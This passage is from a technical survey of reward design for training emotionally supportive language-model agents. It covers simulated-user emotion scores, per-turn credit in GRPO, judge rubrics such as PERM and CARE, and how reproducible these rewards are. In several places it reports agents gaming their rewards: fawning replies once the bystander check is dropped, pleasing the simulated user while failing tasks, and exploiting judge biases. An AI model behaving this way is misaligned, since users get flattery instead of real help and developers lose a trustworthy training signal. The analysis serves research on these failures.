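Every scenario has three anchors, which mark the user's state at the start, after a success and after a failure. A language model proposes them from a written guide, and a second model checks that they are reachable. Success means a realistic good outcome, so a partner whose anniversary the agent forgot may still be somewhat hurt at the end of a conversation that gets the highest score.

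The final reward measures how far the user has moved from the start towards success, which counts as +1, or failure, which counts as −1. Suppose a user starts with a negative emotion score of 80 and a relationship score of 20, and success means reaching 30 and 50. If the conversation ends at 55 and 35, negative emotion has fallen by 25 of the 50 points needed and the relationship score has risen by 15 of the 30 needed. Progress is 0.5 on both, so the final reward, which is their average, is also 0.5.

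Losses can weigh more than gains on this scale. If failure in the same scenario is (100, 0), a turn that makes the user 10 points more upset moves them halfway to failure and scores −0.5 for emotion, while one that makes them 10 points less upset scores only +0.2.

### Centring the per-turn rewards

EIBench's training method, CTC-GRPO (centred turn-credit GRPO), keeps this final reward and adds a credit for each reply. The simulated user already updates both scores after every reply, so the method needs no extra judge. The per-turn reward is

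per-turn reward = ½ × (fall in negative emotion) / 100 + ½ × (rise in relationship) / 100

The program subtracts the rollout's average per-turn reward from each turn's reward, multiplies the result by 15 and adds it to the rollout's ordinary GRPO advantage. The table shows one way the user could have moved from (80, 20) to (55, 35), assuming an ordinary advantage of +1.

| Reply | Change in negative emotion | Change in relationship | Per-turn reward | Centred credit | Total advantage |
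|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | +10 | 0.15 | +1.25 | +2.25 |
| 2 | +10 | −5 | −0.075 | −2.125 | −1.125 |
| 3 | −15 | +10 | 0.125 | +0.875 | +1.875 |

The average per-turn reward is 0.2 / 3, or about 0.067, and the centred credits sum to zero. Plain GRPO would give all three replies +1. With the credits, training makes the second reply less likely even though the conversation went well. Real credits are usually smaller because EIBench's prompt limits each change to 8 points, or 10 in extreme cases.

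Without centring, this rollout would receive another 15 × 0.067 = 1 point of advantage on every reply. The final reward already covers the user's overall progress, so the method would count it twice. The extra points would also distort GRPO's comparison of rollouts within a group. A rollout that did worse than its group, with an ordinary advantage of −0.8, would average +0.2 if its user had improved by the same amount, so training would reinforce it.

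Centring measures each reply against the rest of its own conversation, so it can penalise a reply that helped. If the per-turn rewards are 0.08, 0.08 and 0.02, the third reply improved the user's state but receives a credit of −0.6. Centring can also penalise a necessary question. If a question does not change the user's state and so earns 0, and the next two replies earn 0.08 and 0.04 by using the answer, the credits are −0.6, +0.6 and 0. Reward-to-go would have given the question 0.12 before discounting, as much as the reply that followed it. CTC-GRPO relies on the final reward to make up for this, since questions that lead to better endings raise the advantage of the whole rollout.

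### What happened when EIBench removed each part

The EIBench team trained Qwen3-8B with eight rollouts per scenario and up to eight replies per rollout. They then repeated the training, leaving out a different part of the method each time. On the test's scale, +100 is the success anchor and −100 is the failure anchor.

| Version | Comforting the user | Repairing trust | Building rapport | Average |
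|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −43.3 | −35.9 | +14.6 | −22.4 |
| Full CTC-GRPO | +43.5 | +15.6 | +37.8 | +22.4 |
| Without the floor on the standard deviation | +30.2 | +10.1 | +37.2 | +14.4 |
| Without centring | +23.6 | +7.8 | +14.2 | +10.0 |
| Without per-turn reward | −6.2 | −14.1 | +22.6 | −4.9 |

The average includes a fourth kind of scenario, in which the agent has to hold a boundary under pressure.

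Without the per-turn reward, the average drops from +22.4 to −4.9. That is still 17.5 points better than the untrained model, so the final reward helped, but the gain is only about 40% of the full method's. Improvement also stopped after about 80 of the 250 training steps, so longer training would probably not have closed the gap. This is the strongest evidence in these projects that the lack of a per-turn signal limits emotional dialogue training, although EIBench reports one figure per version and no variation between runs.

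Per-turn rewards without centring were less reliable. They worked better than the final reward alone in comforting and repair but worse in building rapport, where the agent finished no better than the untrained model. Performance declined during training soon after the average reward became positive, which fits the explanation that improving conversations received the extra points.

GRPO can turn a small difference in scores into a large advantage. In the earlier example with emotion scores of 70, 70, 70 and 72, the two extra points produced an advantage of +1.73. EIBench limits this effect by never dividing by a standard deviation below 0.1. With that floor, the same two points (0.02 on the reward scale) would give an advantage of only +0.15.

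The weight of 15 also needs to be set carefully. EIBench tested weights of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, and results were best between 10 and 15. At 20, the per-turn credits apparently began to outweigh the final reward.

Most of the gains remained when another language model played EIBench's users, but they carried over only partly to other tests. On SAGE, the trained 8-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 16.3 to 28.7. RLVER's best agent, which started from a similar score but trained on SAGE-style conversations, reached 79.2 on RLVER's own version of the test. Much of what each agent learns therefore seems specific to the scenarios and simulated users it trained with.

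Longer replies don't explain the improvement. The untrained model's replies grew from 78 characters on the first turn to 161 on the eighth, and it seemed to write more as the user became more upset. The trained agent's replies peaked at 130 characters on the third turn and then became shorter.

### Comparing replies to the same message

*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* compares replies to the same message on every turn, whereas MICA and CTC-GRPO do so only on the first. Its agent, LUSTER, helps people find trains, hotels and restaurants. On each turn, LUSTER writes six replies, and the simulated user reacts to each with an emotion that the program converts to +1, 0 or −1. The program then calculates each reply's emotion advantage as GRPO does, but compares these six replies instead of whole rollouts.

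If the reactions are +1, +1, 0, 0, 0 and −1, the average is 0.17 and the standard deviation is 0.69. The two replies that pleased the user get +1.21, the neutral ones −0.24 and the bad one −1.70. All six follow the same history, so none gets credit for earlier replies. When all six reactions are the same, the program discards the group. Otherwise it picks one reply at random and continues the conversation from there.

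The emotion advantage depends only on the user's next reaction, so it misses any later benefits of a reply. LUSTER therefore has a second reward for the task, which subtracts 1 point per turn and, at the end, adds 80 for success or subtracts 40 for failure. Two more networks estimate how much each reply contributes to that outcome. Training adds one tenth of the task advantage to the emotion advantage.

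The team tested the rewards separately on two small language models, with 3,000 simulated conversations for each version. Sentiment is the user's average reaction, on a scale from −1 to +1. Factual errors are details that the agent's reply left out or invented, compared with what it had planned to say.

| Version | Llama: success | Llama: sentiment | Llama: factual errors | Phi: success | Phi: sentiment |
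|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% | 47.5% | 0.310 |
| Emotion advantage | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% | 49.8% | 0.345 |
| Task reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% | 50.8% | 0.324 |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% | 51.2% | 0.316 |

With the emotion advantage alone, the Llama agent pleased the simulated user more but completed fewer tasks and made more errors. The simulated user evidently reacted well to some incomplete or wrong replies, just as the kettle customer thanked the agent for a failed refund. The Phi agent improved on both measures, so the drop in task performance isn't inevitable, but a developer can't count on avoiding it.

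Adding the emotion advantage to the task reward made little difference. Success rose by 1.1 percentage points for Llama and 0.4 for Phi, but with 3,000 conversations per version, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Sentiment rose slightly for one model and fell slightly for the other. The reward may be part of the problem, because its three levels are coarse and the simulated user is only moderately good at predicting emotions (an F1 score of 52% across seven categories).

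LUSTER was also one of the few agents of this kind tested with real people. Crowdworkers reported success in 90.9% of conversations with the full agent and 87.8% with a version that had neither emotion modelling nor reinforcement learning. They rated their feelings afterwards at 4.22 and 4.05 out of 5, respectively. Each figure comes from about 100 ratings, and the team claims statistical significance only against an older system. The two versions also differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show what the emotion advantage contributed.

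The agent's behaviour did change. In the logs, the full agent asked for clarification in 72.7% of conversations, compared with 53.1% for the simpler version, and ended warmly in 22.2%, compared with 10.2%. It sometimes asked too many questions. After one user had received everything they wanted and said thanks, the agent asked what day they would like to travel.

### Playing several endings from one point

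A more thorough method would follow each alternative reply to the end of the conversation. Doing this for six replies on each of eight turns would take 6⁸ (about 1.7 million) conversations. Two recent projects do it selectively, using simulated users whose state a program can save and restore.

*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) restores the simulated user's mental state, simulates the next few turns, and rewards the reply for the improvement over those turns. It measures emotional soothing and help with thinking separately, then weights them by what the user currently prefers, so a good analysis gets a smaller reward when the user mainly wants comfort.

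*Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the choice of strategy from the wording. At a few saved points in each conversation, the agent tries two strategies, such as asking a question or offering reassurance, with two wordings of each. The program runs all four versions to the end, and a judge model scores the outcomes.

Suppose a value network predicts an outcome of 0.55 before the agent chooses a strategy, and 0.60 after it chooses to ask a question. The two wordings of the question lead to outcomes of 0.70 and 0.54, which average 0.62. If the agent used the first wording, the reward is 0.62 − 0.55 = +0.07 for the strategy and 0.70 − 0.60 = +0.10 for the wording. A good strategy can therefore get credit even when the agent phrases it badly. An emotional-support conversation with four saved points requires 12 more endings.

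In emotional support, this training raised the average outcome from 0.582 to 0.624. Training with a single value estimate for both strategy and wording lowered it from the same starting point to 0.549. The test had only 100 scenarios, so smaller differences are uncertain, but persuasion and price negotiation showed the same pattern.

The judge model gives each outcome two scores from 0 to 4, one for how much the user's emotions improved and one for how feasible the resulting plan of action is. Nearly all of the gain came from the plan score, which rose from 2.36 to 2.68. Human annotators then compared the trained agent with ProCoT, a method that had GPT-5.5 analyse the conversation before replying. The judge model had rated the trained agent higher than ProCoT on plans and lower on emotional improvement, but the annotators preferred the trained agent's comforting and ProCoT's suggestions.

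## Written criteria applied by a language-model judge

A simulated user's mood shows whether a reply pleased one character, but developers often have their own view of what good support is. They can write that view down as criteria and have a judge model score each reply against them. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is the simplest case, a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. Emotional support needs more criteria, and a language model has to apply most of them.

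### PERM: supporter, seeker and bystander

In *PERM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier rewards measured empathy from only one side. RLVER, for example, scores how the user feels but not how well the agent understood them. PERM follows the Empathy Cycle, a 1981 theory in which a supporter grasps what someone is feeling and expresses that understanding, and the person then feels understood.

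The agent first writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, gives three scores from 1 to 5:

- resonation: whether the analysis identifies the user's feelings, their causes and any unspoken need
- expression: whether the reply sounds natural and suits this person
- reception: how the user would probably feel on reading the reply

PERM rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and combines them with a harmonic mean:

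empathy = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception)

A harmonic mean is pulled toward the lowest score more than an ordinary average is. If the rescaled scores are 1, 1 and 0.2, the ordinary average is 0.73 but the harmonic mean is 0.43, so a perceptive, well-worded reply that leaves the user unmoved gets a low reward.

The judge model also rates the reply as a bystander would, on usefulness, clarity, concision, neutrality and accuracy. Its instructions state that emotional expressiveness alone must not raise this score. PERM subtracts half of whatever the reply falls short of full marks:

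reward = empathy − 0.5 × (1 − bystander score)

With a bystander score of 0.8, the reply above would end up with 0.43 − 0.10 = 0.33.

The bystander score limits flattery. When the team weakened or removed it, the agent began giving fawning replies that didn't solve the user's problem. On the EQ-Bench3 role-play test, the agent trained without it had its warmth score rise from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20, but its overall score fell from 66.6 to 64.9 out of 100.

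Removing the expression score left the overall result almost unchanged, at 66.2. The published prompt for that score gives the judge the agent's analysis instead of its reply. This may be a misprint, but if the training code did the same, the score never measured how the reply was worded.

Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with PERM on 3,000 opening messages took under six hours on four GPUs and cost less than $30 in judge fees. The model's EQ-Bench3 score rose from 60.1 to 66.6, compared with 62.3 for training with a general-purpose reward model and 61.8 for RLVER's released agent. However, PERM trains on single replies, so training does not account for how a reply affects the rest of the conversation.

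### What readers thought of PERM's replies

Wang and colleagues also ran a blinded study with 68 people recruited online. Participants read a scenario and two replies in random order. They chose which reply showed a better understanding of the user's emotions and which better resolved the situation.

On everyday scenarios, PERM beat the untrained model 62.5% of the time on both empathy and resolving the situation. It beat the agent trained on the general-purpose reward model 61.1% of the time on resolving the situation, but tied with it on empathy at 50.0%. On the harder EQ-Bench3 scenarios, it beat that agent 66.7% of the time on empathy and 72.2% of the time on resolving the situation. Each figure has a margin of error of about ten points.

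Wang and colleagues summarise this in their abstract as "a 70% preference". The average across all comparisons is below 70%, so the phrase describes PERM's best results. The participants were also reading about other people's troubles, so they were closer to PERM's bystander than to its seeker.

### Kardia-R1: a rubric and an emotion label

Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Kardia-R1*, wanted a reward that people could inspect. Their agent writes its understanding of the user, its reasoning, one of 32 emotion labels and then a reply. The reward is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

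- a format score for including all the required parts
- an emotion score of 1 if the label matches the one in the dataset, and 0 otherwise
- a rubric score, in which a small judge model (Qwen3-8B) rates the reply for relevance, fluency, empathy, fit with the user's persona, and safety

A correct label therefore adds as much reward as raising the reply's rubric score from the minimum to the maximum. A program can check whether the agent's label matches the dataset's, but the dataset's label can be debatable. In one published example, a woman has turned down advances from her friend's boyfriend. The dataset labels her emotion "caring", but Kardia-R1 chose "faithful", which Yuan and colleagues present as a strength of their agent. With perfect format and a rubric score of 0.8, "faithful" would receive (1 + 0 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.60, while "caring" would receive 0.93.

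Most of Kardia-R1's improvement came before reinforcement learning. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, supervised training on example conversations raised the empathy score from 2.59 to 3.74 out of 5, and reinforcement learning with the rubric then raised it only to 3.79. The rubric improved fit with the persona more, from 4.39 to 4.64. Its main advantage here was that it avoided the drop in empathy, to 3.10, that occurred when a general-purpose reward model was used instead.

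Three psychology experts compared Kardia-R1's replies with those of GPT-4o and PsyLLM, a counselling model, in 160 test cases. They preferred Kardia-R1, especially for empathy and relevance. When the experts could not agree, a language model made the final decision, so some verdicts may not be human. The experts did not compare Kardia-R1 with the version that had only supervised training, so it is unclear how much the rubric contributed to their preference.

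### CARE: a new rubric for every turn

PERM and Kardia-R1 apply the same criteria to every message. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a mistake because someone may need reassurance at first, then help making sense of a conflict, and finally practical guidance. Their method, CARE (Context-Adaptive Rubric Evolution), trains a language model to write a new rubric for each turn.

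Every rubric covers cognitive, affective and proactive empathy, which match the three needs in MICA (being understood, being comforted and feeling able to act). In CARE, cognitive empathy also includes helping the user see the situation differently.

The rubric writer gives each kind a weight, and the three weights sum to one. It also writes a few criteria for each kind, with a description of what would earn each score from 0 to 5. The judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scores the reply on every criterion, and the program calculates

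reward = w₁ × cognitive + w₂ × affective + w₃ × proactive

where the w's are the weights and each other term is the average score on that kind's criteria, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose a user who missed out on a promotion writes, "I must be useless." The rubric writer sets the weights at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, with two criteria for each kind. One reply comforts the user, and another offers a plan for the next application.

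| Kind of empathy | Weight | Comforting reply: scores | Average, rescaled | Planning reply: scores | Average, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 0.3 | 3 and 3 | 0.6 | 4 and 4 | 0.8 |
| Affective | 0.5 | 5 and 4 | 0.9 | 2 and 2 | 0.4 |
| Proactive | 0.2 | 2 and 2 | 0.4 | 5 and 5 | 1.0 |
| Reward | | | 0.71 | | 0.64 |

The comforting reply scores higher, although equal weights would have given it 0.63 and the planning reply 0.73. If the user later asks how to prepare for the next round, the rubric writer might change the weights to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The same criterion scores would then give the comforting reply 0.56 and the planning reply 0.82.

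The agent writes six replies to each message, and GRPO compares them under the same rubric, so an unusually strict rubric favours none of them. CARE replaces the original reward in RLVER's or MICA's training method. The simulated user still carries on the conversation, but its mood no longer determines the reward.

### Training the rubric writer

The rubric writer is a Qwen3-8B model, which Huang and colleagues trained in two stages. In the first stage, it learned from 1,500 examples, each pairing a conversation with a rubric for the next reply. The conversations came from two existing collections that label the supporter's strategies. The team assigned each strategy to one kind of empathy, so questioning counts as cognitive, validation as affective and advice as proactive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote each rubric based on the labels and the supporter's actual reply, and two other language models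 checked it.

The second stage used 2,800 pairs of replies written by leading commercial and open models. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which reply was better. The rubric writer wrote a rubric after seeing only the conversation, and a judge model used it to score both replies. The rubric writer earned a higher reward when the reply that people preferred scored higher. The reward calculation limits how much any single criterion can add, so a large score difference on one criterion can't decide the outcome alone.

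A smaller reward depended on the order of the weights. For instance, if the preferred reply mostly used affective strategies, affective empathy was supposed to have the highest weight. Before this second stage, the rubric writer nearly always gave cognitive empathy the most weight. Afterwards, affective empathy had the most weight early in a conversation, and cognitive empathy overtook it at around the eighth turn.

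Huang and colleagues tested the rubric writer on 166 new pairs. After the first stage, the reply people preferred scored higher under its rubrics in 47.6% of pairs, the other reply scored higher in 28.3%, and the rest were ties. After the second stage, which trained the writer on preferences, the figures were 59.4% and 29.1%. The second stage thus turned many ties into correct choices but didn't reduce the number of wrong ones.

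### How much CARE gained

The table shows scores from one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the agents started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. SentientBench is another name for the SAGE test.

| Agent | SentientBench | EQ-Bench3 | EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.6 | 43.4 | 16.0 |
| PERM | 9.3 | 47.1 | 14.5 |
| Kardia-R1 | 26.7 | 24.0 | 12.7 |
| RLVER | 53.1 | 44.0 | 14.7 |
| MICA (reproduced) | 83.5 | 51.9 | 28.1 |
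| CARE in MICA's training method | 97.8 | 58.8 | 81.2 |
| CARE in RLVER's training method | 98.9 | 59.6 | 83.5 |

CARE beat MICA, the strongest earlier method, by 15 points on SentientBench, 8 on EQ-Bench3 and 55 on EMPA. The size of these gains depends heavily on the judge, though CARE also came first under the other two judges the team tried. PERM and Kardia-R1 did poorly in the long conversations of SentientBench and EMPA, which suggests that learning to write one good reply is not enough to support someone over many turns.

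The 55-point gain probably overstates CARE's advantage over MICA. MICA reports a score of 58.2 on EMPA after training the same starting model, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge. That is about twice what Huang and colleagues measured for their reproduction. The two teams' scores for the untrained model nearly match (15.7 and 16.0), so the difference probably lies in the reproduced agent. Compared with MICA's published result, CARE's lead would be about 25 points.

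The comparison with RLVER also doesn't isolate the effect of the rubric, because CARE adds both a rubric and per-turn rewards, and per-turn rewards alone can produce large gains.

Human annotators also preferred CARE. Fifteen annotators with a background in psychology read conversations and chose between anonymous replies from three agents. Excluding ties, they chose CARE 51.5% of the time, RLVER 24.6% and MICA 23.9%, compared with a third each by chance. They chose RLVER and MICA about equally often, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored MICA 30 points higher on SentientBench. The annotators judged one reply at a time, so their choices do not show whether CARE handles a whole conversation better.

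### Fixed or adaptive criteria

Huang and colleagues tested which parts of the rubric need to change from turn to turn. They trained agents with simpler rewards and scored the agents on SentientBench, this time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge.

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Full CARE | 91.4 |
| New criteria each turn, equal weights | 64.2 |
| New weights each turn, the same six criteria | 41.6 |
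| Rubric writer without preference training | 28.2 |
| MICA's reward model instead of a rubric | 22.9 |

Changing the criteria and changing the weights both helped. But the agent whose rubric writer had no preference training scored only 28.2, even though its criteria and weights changed every turn. This was lower than the score of the agent with six fixed criteria and weights from the fully trained writer. An adaptive rubric is therefore not necessarily better than a fixed one, and much of CARE's advantage seems to come from the 2,800 human judgements. One reason may be that an untuned rubric often produces ties, which give GRPO no signal.

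The team didn't report an agent with both fixed criteria and fixed weights, which would have been the most direct comparison with PERM. The score of 22.9 for MICA's reward model is also weak evidence against learned scorers, because the reproduced MICA agent scored 79.0 with the same judge. The reward model evidently works much better with MICA's own training method.

*From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison with PERM. Its method, PereGRM, keeps PERM's dimensions but has the judge write new criteria for each user, based on the user's personality and past conversations. On users with unfamiliar personality types, the judge used in training scored PereGRM 4.34 out of 5 and PERM 4.04. A different judge found a smaller gap, scoring them 3.32 and 3.22. PereGRM's judge also had more information about each user, so even this small gain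 may not come from the user-specific criteria.

Writing new criteria each time also adds noise, because the same reply can get a different score under a different set of criteria. PereGRM's results improved from 4.34 to 4.44 when the judge wrote eight sets of criteria for each reply and averaged the scores, but this required many more calls to the judge.

*EvoRubrics* (2026) argues that fixed criteria stop distinguishing good replies from better ones as the policy improves. They are also open to reward hacking, which *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reduces by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step. On medical and scientific questions, the method raised scores from a stronger judge by up to 7%, and leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. CARE's changing criteria might have a similar benefit, but Huang and colleagues did not test for it.

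### Readable criteria, learned judgement

A developer can learn more from a rubric than from a single score. In one of CARE's published cases, a user is frustrated by a leaking pipe and a brother who won't help, and the rubric gives proactive empathy the highest weight, 0.45. The agent's reply scored 4 and 3 for proactive empathy but 3 and 2 for affective empathy. From this, a developer can see that the reply was practical but did little to acknowledge the user's frustration, and can object to the weights if they seem wrong.

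The reward still depends on two trained networks. The rubric writer sets the weights, such as 0.45 rather than 0.35, and the judge scores sentences, such as a 3 rather than a 4. The rubric writer gives a short reason before each weight, but that reason may not be what produced the weight, as with the inner thoughts of RLVER's simulated users. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. If the judge favors long or flattering replies, that bias enters the reward however carefully the developer words the criteria.

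The wording of the criteria often leaves the judge a lot of freedom. PERM reserves its top expression score for a reply that "feels like a line from a great novel or a wise mentor", and one of CARE's criteria gives a 5 for "a brilliantly nuanced, multi-step approach". These descriptions don't specify what separates a 4 from a 5.

Human judges have the same trouble. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowdworkers with experts who applied the same written criteria for empathy. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their median agreement was 0.33. The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 criteria. Results from PERM's online participants and CARE's psychology-trained annotators may therefore not be comparable.

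An adaptive rubric is also harder to review than a fixed one. A developer can read PERM's four prompts in a few minutes. CARE trained for 100 steps with batches of 8 and conversations of 8 turns. If each batch contained 8 conversations, the rubric writer produced 6,400 rubrics. The rubrics in its training examples average about 970 words, and at that length the full set would be about 6 million words, so a developer could check only a sample.

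## Whether explicit rewards are more stable and transparent than learned ones

Wang and colleagues present RLVER's emotion scores as a way around "the opacity pitfalls of learned reward functions", and they call the scores deterministic. The claim runs together three properties that a reward can have separately:

- reproducible: the same transcript always gets the same number
- transparent: a person can read the reason for the number, and it is the real reason
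- stable: training doesn't collapse, and a higher score still means a better conversation after long training

A scorer that gave one point per exclamation mark would be reproducible and transparent, but its scores would be useless as a measure of user satisfaction once an agent had trained on them. The four sources of reward compare as follows.

| Source | Reproducible | Transparent | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
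| Formula applied to records | Yes | Yes | Yes, for what the records cover |
| Satisfaction estimator | Yes, while its weights stay fixed | No | Weak, because it goes out of date and has loopholes |
| Simulated user's mood | Not by default | Partly, because the written reasons may not be the real ones | Partly, because some gains shrink when another model plays the user |
| Rubric and judge model | Not by default | Partly, because the criteria are readable but the marks are hard to explain | Partly, because the size of the gain depends on the judge |

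### Scoring the same transcript twice

An explicit reward is most clearly stable and transparent when a formula computes it. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generates training tasks for service agents by turning an organisation's written rules into database constraints, so that the database rejects forbidden actions. The reward compares the database's final state with the required one, and anyone who repeats the comparison gets the same answer. Zeng and colleagues prefer this to a judge model because judges' scores can be noisy and an agent can learn to hold convincing conversations without making the right change to the database. After supervised training and reinforcement learning, their agent succeeded in 79.5% of tasks on τ²-Bench, a test of tool-using service agents, compared with 40.7% for the model they started from. However, the reward doesn't reflect how the customer felt,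 because the database has no record of it.

Learned scorers are also reproducible, which weakens the contrast Wang and colleagues draw. P[Love], the network that predicts whether a Meta AI user will give a heart, turns a transcript into a probability without choosing words at random. Unless someone retrains it, the same transcript gets the same score, apart from rounding. Although P[Love] is opaque, it is more reproducible than the emotion score.

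A language model that plays a user normally picks each word of its analysis partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Wang and colleagues list a temperature of 1 for the agent but give none for the simulated user. Each change in emotion comes from the generated text, so only the arithmetic at the end of their scoring is certain to be deterministic.

The version of the model also matters. The same list of settings gives DeepSeek-V3-1226 as the simulated user. But when describing the harder user, the team writes that it chose this model "in this version of the user simulator" because the model follows strict instructions more closely, which suggests that the ordinary user may have run on a different one. Versions can differ a lot. The December 2024 and March 2025 versions of DeepSeek-V3 scored 37.6 and 54.4 on SAGE's leaderboard, though there they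 play the supporter instead of the user.

The most direct test of stability would be to score one transcript many times and report the spread, but none of these projects does this, so the evidence is indirect. When Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rate the quality of SAGE's conversations, they averaged three runs, which would be pointless with a deterministic scorer. Across three random seeds in Huang and colleagues' tests, RLVER's average score on SAGE's test had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 2.5 points, depending on the judge. That test has 100 scenarios, so if their scores vary independently, the standard deviation for a single conversation would typically be ten times as large (√100), or about 12 to 25 points. This estimate is rough because it is based on only three runs, and it includes variation in the agent's wording as well as in the scoring.

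GRPO can turn even a little noise into large advantages, as in the earlier example where two extra points produced an advantage of +1.73. Over many groups, errors like these mostly cancel out, so their main effect is to slow training. A consistent bias, such as always adding 5 points when the agent calls the user brave, doesn't cancel out because it pushes the agent the same way in every group.

Reproducibility is less valuable than it sounds, because a scorer can make the same mistakes every time. Setting the simulated user's temperature to zero would remove most of the randomness, but it could make the user easier to exploit. The same character would answer the same message the same way every time, so the agent could learn one sequence of replies that works on that character. Some randomness forces the agent to handle different answers to the same message.

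### A partial answer key

The main objection to calling the emotion score "verifiable" is that DeepSeek-V3 is itself a learned network, and nobody can look up the correct score. The best reply is that anyone can read much of what goes into the score, including the character's persona, background and hidden intention, and the thoughts that precede each change in its mood.

These documents give every character written rules about which replies should raise or lower its score. A reader can therefore check whether a score moved in the right direction, but not whether it moved by the right amount. For example, if a character wants criticism but its score rises by 8 when the agent offers only praise, the reader can tell that the simulated user did not follow its rules.

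Wang and colleagues used this openness when they created the harder version of the simulated user by editing instructions, although that version trained worse agents. To make a similar change to the reward, Meta's team would have needed different training data for P[Love] or another scorer alongside it.

Reading the conversations can also reveal a bias that average scores don't show. When Zhang and colleagues tried GPT-4o as the simulated user, they checked conversations by hand and found that it rewarded superficial reassurance, such as telling someone that everything would be fine. DeepSeek-V3 gave lower scores to comforting replies that didn't address the causes of the problem. Comparing the two simulated users presumably made the bias easier to notice.

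The simulated users write too much for a developer to read it all. By the earlier estimate, the first 350 steps of PPO training took about 11,200 conversations. At eight replies each, the simulated users would have written nearly 90,000 sets of reasons, and four times as many under GRPO. A developer can read a sample, or use another language model to read the rest, but that adds another scorer to check.

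### Whether the stated reason is the real one

In RLVER, the simulated user's language model writes its analysis first and the number last. The model generates the number from text that includes the analysis, so the analysis can influence the number, whereas a reason written afterward could only justify it.

Zhang and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that the thoughts and the scores are at least consistent with each other. They had DeepSeek-V3 compare the characters' inner thoughts with 12 statements from the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of relationships such as counselling. Chatbots with higher emotion scores also tended to get higher ratings for the thoughts they had prompted, with a correlation of 0.82. Separately, four annotators judged the thoughts and predicted changes in 100 dialogue contexts and found them reasonable 89.5% of the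 time.

Neither result establishes that the thoughts produced the scores. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the thoughts, chose the scores and rated the thoughts, so a single bias toward a certain kind of reply could have shaped all three. A thought can also give a plausible reason for a score that isn't the real one. For example, if the network adds points for long replies and then cites the agent's patience, an annotator will probably accept the explanation.

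A rubric in the training data for CARE's rubric writer gives a reason that contradicts its weights. In this example, published by Huang and colleagues, a manager is struggling with a team member who doesn't want to change a process that already works. The rubric calls proactive empathy "equally critical as cognitive empathy here", but gives it a weight of 0.35 and cognitive empathy 0.40. Two judge models had approved this rubric. They checked whether the criteria were specific, clear and free of overlap, and whether their own scores for the supporter's reply were close, but not whether the reasons matched the weights.

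A more serious problem appears in another published example, which gives affective empathy a low weight on the grounds that "the bulk of the response is dedicated to problem-solving". DeepSeek-V4-Pro could write this because its input included the supporter's real reply. The rubric writer learns to imitate such reasons from the conversation alone, so it may justify its weights by describing a reply that does not exist yet.

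A developer could test whether the simulated user's written reasons determine its score by editing them. For example, the developer could change "she feels dismissed" to "she feels understood" in the analysis, leave the rest alone, and have the model generate the score again. If the score barely changes, the analysis does not determine it. Neither Wang's team nor Huang's reports such a test. Without one, the written reasons are best treated as clues about where to look for a fault.

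### Swapping the simulated user in SAGE

An emotion score that measures something about the conversation shouldn't depend too much on which language model plays the user. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having four models play SAGE's users in turn. The last column compares each model's ranking of ten chatbots with DeepSeek-V3's, and a value of 1 means the two rankings have the same order.

| Model playing the user | Average score given | Rank correlation with DeepSeek-V3 |
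|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.5 | – |
| GPT-4o | 64.8 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 58.3 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 with reasoning | 63.9 | 0.94 |

The paper's table gives a correlation of 0.84 between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and 0.85 between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. These two of the six pairs contradict an appendix, which reports a correlation above 0.91 for every pair.

The rankings are still similar enough to be useful for choosing a chatbot. The scale is much less dependable, since changing the simulated user can add 18 points to the average. GPT-4o's higher scores favour a particular kind of reply, which changes which rollout scores highest in a GRPO group. A uniform increase wouldn't matter, because GRPO uses only the differences within a group.

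Agreeing on a ranking of chatbots is also easier than agreeing on the comparisons used in training. The chatbots on SAGE's leaderboard score from 19 to 80, and each score is an average over 100 conversations, so random errors largely cancel out. GRPO compares a few conversations from the same agent, which may differ only slightly. Suppose a single conversation's score is typically off by 15 points. An average of 100 would then be off by about 1.5, which is small enough to separate most chatbots, but each score in a group of four rollouts would still be off by 15. Two simulated users could therefore agree almost perfectly about the leaderboard and still often disagree about which of those four conversations went best.

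### How EIBench's gains survived a new user

*EIBench* gives more direct evidence because it applies the swap to trained agents. Qwen3-Max played the users in training, and the team then tested the agents with both Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had taken no part in training. A score of 0 is the user's starting state, and +100 is a realistic good outcome.

| Agent tested | Qwen3-Max as user | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as user |
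|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +20.6 | +14.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +14.4 | +23.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | −22.4 | −23.7 |
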